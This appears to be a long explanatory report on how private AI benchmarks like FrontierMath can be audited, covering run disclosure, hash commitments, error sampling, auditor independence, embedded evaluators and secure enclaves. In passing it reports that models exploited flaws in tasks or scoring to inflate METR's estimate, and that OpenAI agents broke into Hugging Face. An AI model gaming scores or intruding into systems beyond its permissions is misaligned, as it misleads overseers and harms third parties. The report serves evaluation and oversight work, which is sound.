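A tester can prevent much of this confusion by publishing the conditions of the run, none of which reveals a secret problem:

- the exact version of the model, who hosted it, and whether customers can use it
- the prompt, tools, effort setting, and limits on tokens and time, with the version of the code
- the version of the benchmark, how many problems the model attempted, and which parts the tester left out
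- the number of attempts at each problem and the rule for combining them
- the number of failed calls and what the tester did about them
- the grader, and how often human experts agree with it if it is a model
- the standard error or a confidence interval
- who ran the test, and their ties to the developer
- what has changed since any earlier score.

Most of these items appear in two documents from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (AAIMES), whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. *Best Practice* is guidance from the network, and *What information should AI evaluators share?* is a post by its members. Epoch's log shows why the number of failed calls belongs on the list. Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that companies should explain what changed whenever they revise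 a score.

The same model can get very different scores depending on whether the rule for combining five attempts is to average them, take a majority vote or keep the best one. OpenAI uses the best score at any effort setting, which may overstate the performance a customer will see at the usual setting.

Some of the network's advice is hard to follow on a small private test. The network recommends that testers who adjust prompts or settings for a model do so on one part of a benchmark and report the score on a separate part, which typically contains 20 to 30% of the problems. On Tier 4, the reported score would then be based on 8 to 12 problems, far too few to compare good models. A tester could instead adjust the settings on other mathematics problems, as long as they are similar enough to those in Tier 4.

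The network also recommends keeping full logs of every run. A holder can't publish the logs for secret problems, because they contain the questions. Epoch publishes its harness code and the logs for the 12 public FrontierMath problems. An outsider can run those problems to check that the harness works as described, but 12 are too few to check a score.

### Letting another organisation run the test

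An independent organisation could go further by running the secret problems itself. For FrontierMath, this would need OpenAI's permission. The AAIMES Network suggests that impartial third parties, including its own members, are well suited to keeping hidden test sets and running models on them. Government institutes have less reason than a developer to want a high score, but each new copy of the problems increases the risk of a leak.

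Such a rerun means little unless the original run is repeatable. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of privacy protection for AI agents that operate a computer through its screen, has sensible rules for private testing. Its creators run the private part themselves and refuse to test a model if its host can't adequately promise to delete the data or restrict its use. They also tie each run to fixed versions of the data, code, prompt and grading model, so a second organisation could repeat the run exactly and find out whether the holder had made a mistake.

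Matching scores from two organisations would both be wrong if the answer key were wrong, because both organisations use the same key. Both scores would also be inflated if the model had trained on the problems.

### Matched tests

A matched test gets around contamination by using new problems. The best-known example is GSM1k, described in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). The older GSM8k is a public set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, and by 2024 many models had probably seen some of it in training. The researchers wrote more than a thousand new problems in the same style and ran each model on both sets with the same prompt and scoring rules. These are some of the models with the largest drops:

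| Model | GSM8k (public) | GSM1k (new) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-shepherd-mistral-7b-rl | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 points |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 points |
| phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.2 points |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 points |
| Phind-CodeLlama-34B-v2 | 41.9% | 37.0% | 4.9 points |

A lower score on new problems doesn't prove contamination, because the new problems could be harder. If scores drop by the same amount across many models, the new problems probably are harder, but if only some models' scores drop, those models probably trained on the old problems.

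The order of the models hardly changed. Of the 45 possible pairs among the ten models with the largest drops, only Yi-6B-Chat and Phind-CodeLlama swapped places in the table. The order was likely to hold here because the ten models' scores were far apart and their drops were similar. But the result shows that a test can overstate every model's skill and still rank the models correctly.

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compared 25 entries on public tasks and on held-back tasks. The scores differed by 2.7 points on average. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.87, so roughly 20 of the 300 pairs of entries changed order. This is reassuring, but the same team wrote both sets of tasks, and a matched test by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

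Outsiders could write a matched test for FrontierMath from its published description and its 12 public problems, but it would be expensive. With 100 new problems, a model that scored 93% on Tiers 1 to 3 would have to score about 6 points lower on the new test for the difference to be significant. The writers would also struggle to match the difficulty of problems that take a researcher hours to solve. As with the holdout sets, models from companies without access to FrontierMath could be used to check whether the difficulty matches.

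### Why rankings carry over better than scores

Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. His evidence comes mostly from image recognition. Models that did better on ImageNet generally did better on other sets of images too, although their accuracy changed from one set to the next. Researchers also built ImageNot, a set that resembles ImageNet in little but size. When they trained the leading model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

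For example, suppose model A solves 90% of one test and model B solves 80%, so their odds of solving a problem are 9 to 1 and 4 to 1. If a new test is harder and cuts both models' odds to a third, A will solve 75% and B about 57%. A is still ahead, but both scores have fallen and the gap has grown from 10 points to 18. Changes in difficulty affect all the models in the same direction, so they tend to preserve the ranking but not the scores or the gaps between them. For this reason, *EvalBuilder* (2026), a study of benchmarks built by language models, measures separately whether a new benchmark keeps the old ranking and whether it keeps the old scores.

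Hardt thinks the rule is less safe for language models. Every design in the ImageNot study had the same training data, but companies train language models on different data and rarely disclose all of it, so a weaker model may have had more training for a particular test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared models' rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two tests of mathematical word problems. The rankings disagreed noticeably, but became much more consistent after each model had a short round of extra training.

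Hardt recommends this kind of preparation, in which every model trains on the same relevant data before the test. This is difficult for a private benchmark of commercial models, because outsiders can't freely retrain a closed model, and a holder that supplied its own problems for training would reveal them. Similar public problems might work instead.

Even a matched test can't confirm a lead of two or three problems, because a lead that small could easily reverse by chance. The test is good evidence that one model is better than another only if their original scores clearly differed.

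### Publishing a fingerprint of the problems

A holder can also publish a cryptographic commitment, a short code tied to one secret file, so that outsiders can check that the holder has not quietly changed the test. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a commitment must be hiding, so that the code reveals nothing about the file, and binding, so that nobody can later produce a different file that fits the same code.

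The usual tool is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different string. For each problem, the holder can calculate

fingerprint = SHA-256(problem + answer + r)

where the plus signs mean joining the texts together and r is a long random number that the holder keeps secret. The holder publishes the fingerprints before testing any models. Later it can show a problem, its answer and r to an inspector, who repeats the calculation and compares the result.

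The random number prevents people from guessing the answers. FrontierMath answers are often whole numbers. If the holder published a plain hash of each answer, anyone could hash one number after another until they found a match. At a billion guesses a second, trying every number up to a trillion would take about 17 minutes.

*MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical physics calculations, uses fingerprints in this way. It publishes one SHA-256 code that fixes the numerical details of 1,200 hidden test items, and others for the software that contains the wording and the grader. The software has two versions with different codes, so outsiders can see that something changed, but they need a changelog to learn what. Its creators generate the hidden items from a secret key and can make a new set with another key if the items leak.

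If a whole benchmark has a single fingerprint, an auditor has to see every problem to check it. Separate fingerprints for each problem allow spot checks. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes schemes in which a public random number, released after the commitment, decides which items the holder must reveal, so the holder can't steer the auditor towards its best items. If a holder had secretly altered 14 of 285 problems, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 80% of the time. The auditor would notice the change by comparing the committed problem with the one in the log of the run.

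If Epoch had published fingerprints of the FrontierMath problems before and after correcting the benchmark, an outsider could have compared the two lists and confirmed that 203 of the original 350 problems were unchanged, without reading the problems.

But a fingerprint proves only that a file has stayed the same. It doesn't show that the answers are right, that the developer has never seen the problems, or that the holder used this file in a particular run. OpenAI's copy of the FrontierMath problems, for example, would have the same fingerprints as Epoch's. A holder could also commit to several versions and later reveal only the most convenient one, unless it has to announce in advance which one counts.

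A developer should fix its model before the holder sends any problems, so that it can't tune the model to the test. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* examines a workflow that allows this tuning, because the company sees the test data before it commits to a model. To confirm that the answers came from the fixed model, an outsider would need further evidence, such as a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct while keeping its inputs secret. These proofs are still slow. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, cite a system that needs about 15 minutes for one inference by a language model, and a model may use up to a million tokens on a single FrontierMath problem.

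### Recording scores on a blockchain

Pardasani and Singh propose putting commitments on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep and no single owner can easily rewrite. Their scheme is for tests in which one language model grades another's answers. The grading model receives an answer without its author's name, chooses a score, and publishes a hash of the score combined with a secret random number. The author's identity becomes public only after that. The grading model then reveals its score and random number, and a program on the blockchain checks them against the hash. This prevents the grading model from changing its score once the author is known.

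Pardasani and Singh base their case for the scheme on an experiment in which seven models graded three models' answers to 58 questions, once with the answering model's name shown and once without. They report that names made little difference on factual questions but changed some scores on political ones. The evidence is thin, since only three of the 36 comparisons in their two main tables have p-values below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about two. They also define the effect as the anonymous score minus the named score, but treat positive values as a benefit from being named. They describe the study as a pilot and say that it needs larger samples.

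Even if the bias is real, the blockchain adds fairly little to an ordinary fingerprint, mainly a reliable date. *MedPhysBench* keeps its codes in a project repository, whose owners could in principle rewrite its history. A widely shared ledger would make that harder, but Pardasani and Singh demonstrated their scheme on Anvil, which runs a test blockchain on one's own computer and doesn't offer this protection.

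The record also can't show that the grading was blind. Someone who controls both models could privately tell the grading model which model wrote the answers, and Pardasani and Singh concede that a grading model might recognise another model's style. The record also doesn't stop a company from running a test ten times in private and recording only the best result. Pardasani and Singh expect the scheme to reduce the work of independent reviewers, but they would still have to check the problems, the answers and the run.

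They cite OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath as one motivation, although their scheme would not have helped there. FrontierMath doesn't use a grading model that could be biased. A blockchain entry would have permanently recorded o3's 25.2%, but it would not have explained that score or changed OpenAI's access to the problems.

Committing to the test plan would be more useful. Before the run, the tester could publish the model version, the harness, the budget, the number of attempts and the rule for combining them, and then report every result. Researchers in other fields call this preregistration, and the International Network considers it best practice for AI evaluations too. It requires only a dated public document, not a blockchain, and would make it much harder to choose the most flattering settings after seeing the scores.

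## What an outside audit has to examine

Fingerprints and preregistration don't show whether a private benchmark's stored answers are right or who has already seen them, so someone outside has to read the secret material. In an outside audit, people who work for neither the benchmark's holder nor the companies it tests examine the problems, records and contracts and publish their conclusions. Epoch AI, by contrast, corrected FrontierMath's errors itself, so readers have to trust its account of which problems were faulty.

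### The claim to test

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, starts with three questions: what someone is claiming about an AI system, what they tested, and what evidence shows that the test supports the claim. For GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the narrowest claim is that Astra answered 40 of the 41 private problems correctly, which an auditor can confirm from the records. To confirm that Astra is better than Claude Fable 5.1, the auditor would also have to check that both models worked under comparable conditions. An audit of the benchmark can't establish whether Astra is good at research mathematics, because that requires evidence from outside the benchmark.

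OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also recommends stating the claim. A tester who wants to compare models should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. A tester who wants to know the most a model can do should give it the strongest credible harness, and should label any comparison between differently optimised systems as such. OpenAI's own Tier 4 table uses each model's best effort setting, so by this standard it compares the models at their strongest, possibly under unequal conditions.

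The auditor should write down the claim before opening any files. Otherwise readers may think that confirming the number of right answers also confirms the claim about ability.

### What the auditor needs to see

| Material | What the auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Problem statements and full solutions | Whether each question is complete and its stored answer is right |
| Answer key and grader code | Whether the grader accepts equivalent forms of an answer and rejects wrong ones |
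| Raw transcripts of every run, including abandoned ones | Whether the published score is correct, and whether the model used shortcuts |
| Harness code, settings and bills from model providers | The conditions of each run, and whether the holder left any runs out |
| Change log, with the old versions | Whether the holder changed problems after seeing results, and which models gained |
| A dated list of everyone with access | Who could have leaked or used the problems |
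| Contracts and payments | Who owns the problems, who can block publication, and what the holder's funders receive |

Whether an audit happens may depend on the contracts. An auditor of FrontierMath would need OpenAI's permission to see most of the problems, so OpenAI, whose own models are on the leaderboard, could refuse an audit or attach conditions. The auditor should at least be free to report a refusal publicly.

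An auditor also can't tell from the holder's files whether a model was trained on the problems. That evidence is in the developer's training data and logs, which the auditor could search for distinctive phrases from the problems. The auditor would have to run the search personally, because giving the developer the phrases would leak part of the test.

Each person who joins the audit adds to the risk of a leak. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality to address this risk (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. A benchmark auditor could similarly give each mathematician only the problems in their own field and let only one or two people see the whole answer key.

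### BenchRisk's list of what can go wrong

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the longest list of things for an auditor to look for in this material, in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*. They read the documentation of 26 benchmarks and collected 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users, and 196 precautions. Unlike most writing on AI audits, their system, BenchRisk, is about benchmarks themselves. It groups the failures by whether they affect the test's coverage, its correctness, the consistency of its results, how well users understand those results, or how long the test stays useful.

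Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1 and a likelihood that starts at 1. The risk is the product of the two, and a benchmark earns points for the risk that its precautions remove. For example, letting developers run the test as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. Restricting runs reduces the likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark earns 0.56 points. AILuminate, a safety benchmark, gets these points, but WinoGrande, a public test of common sense, does not. FrontierMath would be hard to score, because Epoch can limit its own runs but OpenAI can run the problems it owns at any time.

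The severities and reductions are expert guesses. When five of the researchers separately scored one benchmark, they all agreed on only 117 of the 196 precautions. McGregor and colleagues also worked from public documents, so a holder can earn points for a precaution it describes but does not carry out. An auditor with access to the files can instead use the list to ask for proof of each precaution the holder claims to take. The total score is less useful, because all 26 benchmarks had significant risk in at least one of the five areas and a reader of a FrontierMath score needs to know which risks apply to it.

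### How many problems to check

Ideally, the auditor would check every problem. But each FrontierMath problem would take hours to check, so the auditor may have to use a sample. The auditor should draw it at random from the full list, since a holder who chose the sample could leave out the doubtful problems.

If an auditor checks 60 random problems and finds errors in 6, the estimated error rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5% to 20%. If no model gets credit on a faulty problem, the highest achievable score could be as low as 80% or as high as 95%. That range is too wide to tell whether a score of 93% means the benchmark is saturated.

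Finding no errors in 60 problems doesn't prove that the test is clean either. If the true error rate were e, the chance of drawing n sound problems in a row would be

(1 − e)^n

If the error rate is e, the chance that n random draws contain no errors is (1 − e)^n. For n = 60, this chance drops below 5% only when e is above about 5%. After n clean draws, the highest plausible error rate is roughly 3/n.

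The formula assumes a very large benchmark. On a benchmark of 285 problems, a sample of 60 already covers a fifth of the test, and the limit is a little lower:

| Problems checked, with no errors found | Faulty problems that could remain among the 285 | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25 | 8.8% |
| 60 | 12 | 4.2% |
| 120 | 5 | 1.8% |
| 180 | 2 | 0.7% |

To show that the error rate is below 1%, an auditor has to check 180 problems, nearly two thirds of the test, and find no errors. Tier 4 has only 41 problems, and a clean sample of 20 would still allow for 4 faulty ones, so the auditor might as well check them all.

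It also makes sense to check every problem that the top models failed, because errors that lower their scores will be among these. But the auditor must not mix these problems with the random ones when estimating the error rate. Take the hypothetical model A from earlier, which solved 267 of the 285 problems. Suppose the auditor checks all 18 that it failed and a random 42 that it solved, and finds 8 errors in the failed group and 1 in the solved group. Adding them up gives 9 errors in 60 problems, or 15%. The right calculation scales up only the random part:

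8 + 267 × (1/42) ≈ 14 faulty problems

This is 5% of the test, a third of the naive figure. On about six of the 14 problems, model A would have got a point it may not have deserved. The estimate of six is very uncertain because it depends on a single error.

Auditors also miss errors, but if two reviewers check the same problems separately, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. If one finds *a* errors, the other finds *b*, and *c* of these are the same, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *c*. Suppose they find 6 and 5. If 4 are the same, they have found 7 different errors out of an estimated 7.5, so they have probably caught nearly all of them. If only 2 are the same, they have found 9 out of an estimated 15. The true total is probably higher in both cases, because the formula assumes that every error is equally easy to spot.

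### Regrading the transcripts

The auditor should first rerun the original grader on the saved answers to see whether it reproduces the published score. Reviewers can then judge the answers themselves. They should solve each problem before they look at the answer key, and they shouldn't know which model gave which answer. If they correct the key, the auditor has to regrade every model with the corrected version, including models that nobody had complained about.

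Auditors should check right answers as well as wrong ones. OpenAI cites METR's test of GPT-5.4, which estimated how long a task the model could complete, measured by the time a human would need. The first estimate was about 13 hours. Reviewers then read the transcripts and found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring. Without those successes, the estimate was about 6 hours.

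FrontierMath leaves less room for such tricks because the model has to produce a specific mathematical object. But a model could calculate a few small cases and guess the general answer from the pattern. Auditors could read the models' ungraded explanations to see how often a right answer came with a sound argument. For Astra, this would mean reading 40 transcripts. Correct guesses count under the rules, so they wouldn't change the published score, but they would make it weaker evidence that the model can do mathematics on its own.

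### What the audit report should tell readers

Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard form for reporting the context of an audit. It covers six things:

- who the auditors are
- what they examined
- how they did it
- what access, time and money they had
- how they were chosen and paid
- who reviewed their work.

The report should also justify its methods and state its assumptions and limitations. The form was written for evaluations of AI models, but all of it applies equally well to a benchmark.

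Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on AI models from 2023 to early 2025, giving each item 0, 1 or 2 for how fully the report covered it. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators examined, but 0.35 for their access and resources and 0.15 for their selection and pay. Seventeen reports, including all seven from outside evaluators, had nothing on selection and pay, although the main reason to read an outside evaluator's report is the evaluator's independence. The scores measure only what a report disclosed, so the work behind a low-scoring report may still have been good.

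A benchmark audit should report the size of the sample and how the auditor drew it, the number of errors of each kind with a 95% confidence interval, corrected scores for all models, and a list of the organisations that have seen the problems. None of this reveals a problem that is still in use. If the benchmark's holder retires a faulty problem, the auditor can publish it in full so that outside mathematicians can judge the auditor's work.

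The report also has to tell readers about anything the holder removed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, is a useful model. It states near the top that, except where it notes otherwise, none of the companies had removed anything important to its conclusions.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. They designed the levels for companies that develop advanced AI, and their audits would cover safety and security practices:

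| Level | What the audit involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly examines particular systems | The best current practice, and the recommended starting point |
| 2 | The auditor sees more internal information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | The auditor takes still less on trust | Not yet feasible |
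| 4 | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Much of the proposal, such as examining how a company uses its own models internally, doesn't apply to a benchmark's holder, but the levels have rough equivalents. An auditor who reads the holder's documents and checks problems the holder selected would be at the lowest level. Drawing the sample independently and reading the contracts would give more confidence. The top level looks as distant here as it does for companies, because nobody can prove from a holder's files that no undisclosed copy of the problems exists elsewhere.

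Brundage and colleagues also recommend that audit findings expire when their assumptions no longer hold. Findings about a benchmark would expire when the holder changes the problems or grader, or gives another party access. Little in an audit of FrontierMath from before June 2026 would apply to version 2.

Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would carry out such audits. Another, Jaime Sevilla, is from Epoch AI. According to the paper, contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

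### Finding and paying an auditor

An audit of 60 FrontierMath problems would take 600 hours in total, or 15 working weeks, if two mathematicians spent five hours each on every problem. That is feasible, but no two people could review all the problems, because they come from many branches of mathematics and a specialist in one may be unable to check a problem in another.

Qualified people are also likely to have conflicts of interest. Some wrote or reviewed problems for FrontierMath, and others may have worked for an AI company. In a narrow field, the few people who can check a problem may know its author. Excluding everyone with a connection could leave nobody to check the hardest problems. A workable rule would be that auditors disclose all connections, have no financial interest in the scores, and never check their own problems or those of close colleagues.

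AI models could reduce the auditor's work by flagging suspicious problems, as they did in Epoch's review. But sending the problems to a commercial model exposes them again, and a model that helps correct a test could later benefit from the corrections. The auditor could instead run a model with public weights on its own computers and leave the final decision to people.

Government institutes, universities and nonprofit evaluators could all organise an audit and hire the mathematicians, but none of them is independent just because of the type of organisation it is. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the condition that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations and has a policy on conflicts of interest, but it accepts free access and computing credits from AI companies.

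Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is still too close to the companies. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of these employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw. The comparison is reasonable, although the ties don't show that METR's findings are wrong, and METR disclosed them voluntarily. Mathematicians who audit a benchmark would face the same difficulty.

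If the holder chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to keep the holder happy. There are several proposals for avoiding this:

- Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a US federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. AI companies that opted in would pay fees to finance the system.
- *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes nonprofit auditors that run benchmarks themselves, with money from companies, governments and donors, so that no single funder is indispensable. Companies would submit a model at least a week before its release, and the auditor would commit to publishing the results at launch.
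- Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the industry.

Assigning auditors seems the most important of these measures, because auditors have less reason to be lenient when they don't need the client's goodwill to get their next job. The federal proposal is for AI developers, though, and would be burdensome for a small research organisation with one benchmark. Several benchmark holders could create a smaller version by paying into a common fund and letting a university or government institute pick the reviewers.

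### Auditors inside AI companies

In the second half of 2026, two leading developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto the findings METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

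The first results show how much it can matter that an auditor may disclose what was removed from its report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it lists which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know how much is missing, but they can't check the reasoning.

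Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR accepted free tokens but no payment, and that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. That is about 27 person-weeks, nearly twice the 15 weeks of reviewing in the FrontierMath example. An audit of a benchmark would be a smaller project than the one METR has already completed.

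OpenAI followed in November with agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. The rules also cover conflicts of interest, disputes and waiting periods. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them. Apollo negotiated the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

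OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but considers the assessors credible and their projects valuable.

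All these arrangements examine developers and their models. The closest to a benchmark audit is the pilot described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Over six weeks, Transluce will review the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, and report to the company and the public. No comparable arrangement seems to exist for an organisation such as Epoch AI or Scale AI that holds a private benchmark and ranks other companies' models on it.

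That gap also affects audits of developers. METR based its main estimate on benchmark scores, combined in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but only 1.4 times as fast when it included models from all developers. One explanation METR considers is that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. Auditors with access to Anthropic's offices can't fully resolve this, because the answer also depends on the benchmarks and on other developers.

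Evaluators who already work inside a developer could still help with a benchmark audit by searching the developer's training data and logs for leaked problems, which the benchmark's holder can't do. Their current agreements would probably have to be extended to allow this.

### How far access helps

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need the same access as employees. It cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose early in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. The argument also applies to benchmarks, because an outsider who sees only the final score can't discover a discarded run or a faulty answer key.

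Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure outside evaluators' results are useful now that companies have promised them access. METR's report on Anthropic illustrates the difficulty, because METR saw a great deal that its readers can't assess for themselves. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

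Both sides are right about benchmarks, but the objection is easier to answer in a benchmark audit than in an audit of a whole company. An auditor can publish the number of errors in a random sample of the benchmark's problems without revealing the problems themselves, and a second auditor can check the result by drawing another sample. A judgement about how much AI speeds up a company's research is much harder to repeat.

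*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, distinguishes rerunning a test from reviewing its design. A benchmark audit needs both, because a rerun can reveal mistakes in the software or scoring, while a design review can show that the test measures the wrong thing. But the Forum's guidance covers safety claims and explicitly excludes general performance tests such as FrontierMath. It also lets developers decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors more control, including the freedom to set their own criteria.

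In its playbook, OpenAI tells evaluators to check for contamination, faulty problems and models that exploit the scoring. Private benchmarks need these checks too. However, OpenAI's list of what a report should disclose doesn't include who paid for the test, who owns it or which developers can read the problems. A report on FrontierMath could therefore follow all of OpenAI's recommendations without mentioning OpenAI's own role. An auditor should run the playbook's technical checks and also examine the contracts and the list of who has access to the problems.

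## Testing a secret model on secret problems in a secure enclave

Each new run of a private benchmark on a commercial model risks leaking the problems, even after an audit has confirmed the answers. The evaluator must either send the problems to the developer's servers or get a copy of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Developers are very reluctant to share the weights, because they cost so much to produce and a thief could use them without any safeguards. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's weights to protect a benchmark.

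So the problems usually go to the developer. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey which estimated that researchers had exposed 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through channels that didn't rule out training on them.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the difficulty more generally. Let P be the information that one side wants to keep private and R the information that it requires from the other side. With D for the developer and E for the evaluator, they have a mutual privacy problem if

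P_D ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_D ≠ ∅

The evaluator and the developer each need something that the other wants to hide. The evaluator needs access to the model. The developer has no direct need to read the test questions, but it may want to be sure that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits, and the simplest way to check is to watch everything the evaluator does, including the questions it asks.

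Bucknall and colleagues think evaluators should be able to hide their methods too. They give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. An AI developer wouldn't need to detect the test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the model throughout. Evaluators have little power to demand privacy, since external testing is mostly voluntary and a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse to take part.

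### Whom each arrangement requires one to trust

Rajore and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research India, sort the possible arrangements by who has to be trustworthy:

| Arrangement | Who can see the problems | Who can see the model | What both sides must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator uses the developer's API | Developer | Developer only | The developer won't keep the problems or train on them |
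| The evaluator runs the model on its own computers | Evaluator only | Evaluator | The evaluator will run the test correctly and, if the weights are secret, protect them |
| A third party runs the test | Third party | Third party | The third party |
| The test runs in a secure enclave | Nobody else | Nobody else | The chip maker, and the software in the enclave |
| The two sides compute the result jointly with cryptography | Nobody else | Nobody else, except for the architecture | The cryptography, and usually that both sides follow the protocol |

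The second arrangement works well for models with public weights, if the evaluator has enough computing power. The third is technically easy, but Bucknall and colleagues expect developers to resist giving control to an intermediary. Someone also has to make sure the intermediary is unbiased.

The last arrangement, secure multi-party computation, needs no special hardware. Each side's computer works on encrypted data and exchanges random-looking messages with the other, and only the result becomes readable. Rajore and colleagues timed it against an enclave and an ordinary computer, using Nvidia's H100 chips for all three:

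| Model | Ordinary computer, per item | Enclave | Multi-party computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base (text) | 1.4 milliseconds | 18% slower | 1.3 seconds (965 times as long) |
| VGG16 (images) | 0.55 milliseconds | 5% slower | 0.33 seconds (598 times) |
| Airavata (Hindi text) | 8.3 milliseconds | 2% slower | 12 seconds (1,461 times) |
| Llama 2 7B (text) | 53 milliseconds | 1% slower | 12 seconds (232 times) |

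They based the times on only ten items each, so the smallest differences may be noise, but the enclave clearly adds little time for the larger models. Rajore and colleagues call the cryptographic method "tractable", which is fair for short tests of small models. But on FrontierMath, a model may produce up to a million tokens per problem, one after another. Even at one second per token, a single problem could take more than 11 days. Testing Llama 2 7B on 5,153 items with the cryptographic method also required the two sides to exchange about 199,000 gigabytes, compared with 26 gigabytes for loading the model and data into an enclave.

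### How an enclave keeps a secret and proves what it is running

Chip makers designed enclaves to protect customers from a dishonest cloud provider, which could otherwise read their data while a program was using it, or run a different program and return false results. Trask and colleagues explain how an enclave prevents both.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them, which it uses to sign messages. Anyone can check a signature using the matching public key, but nobody without the private key can forge one. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for each chip's public key, which confirms that the signature comes from a genuine chip. All the other guarantees fail if these secrets leak.

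To keep data private, the chip creates a separate key each time an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. A technician who removed the memory and read it directly would find only encrypted data.

To prove what it is running, the enclave takes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each layer of software as it loads, from the firmware and operating system up to the application. The chip signs the list of hashes, and the signed list is called an attestation report. Two further details prevent obvious tricks:

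- The user sends the enclave a fresh random number, which the report has to include, so the cloud provider can't reuse an old report.
- The enclave creates a new pair of keys at startup and puts the public one in the report. The user sets up an encrypted connection with that key, so the data can reach only the enclave that the report describes.

Users can't tell from a hash alone what the software does. The source code must also be public and the build reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the code gets a bit-for-bit identical file and therefore the same hash. Users can then read the code, or rely on someone who has, and check that the enclave is running that code and nothing else. If a provider substituted other software, one honest person who rebuilt the code could expose it.

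The lowest layers, such as the chip's firmware, are closed-source, so users have to trust the manufacturer for those. Trask and colleagues point out that these layers are identical for every customer, which makes them poorly suited to attacking a specific customer.

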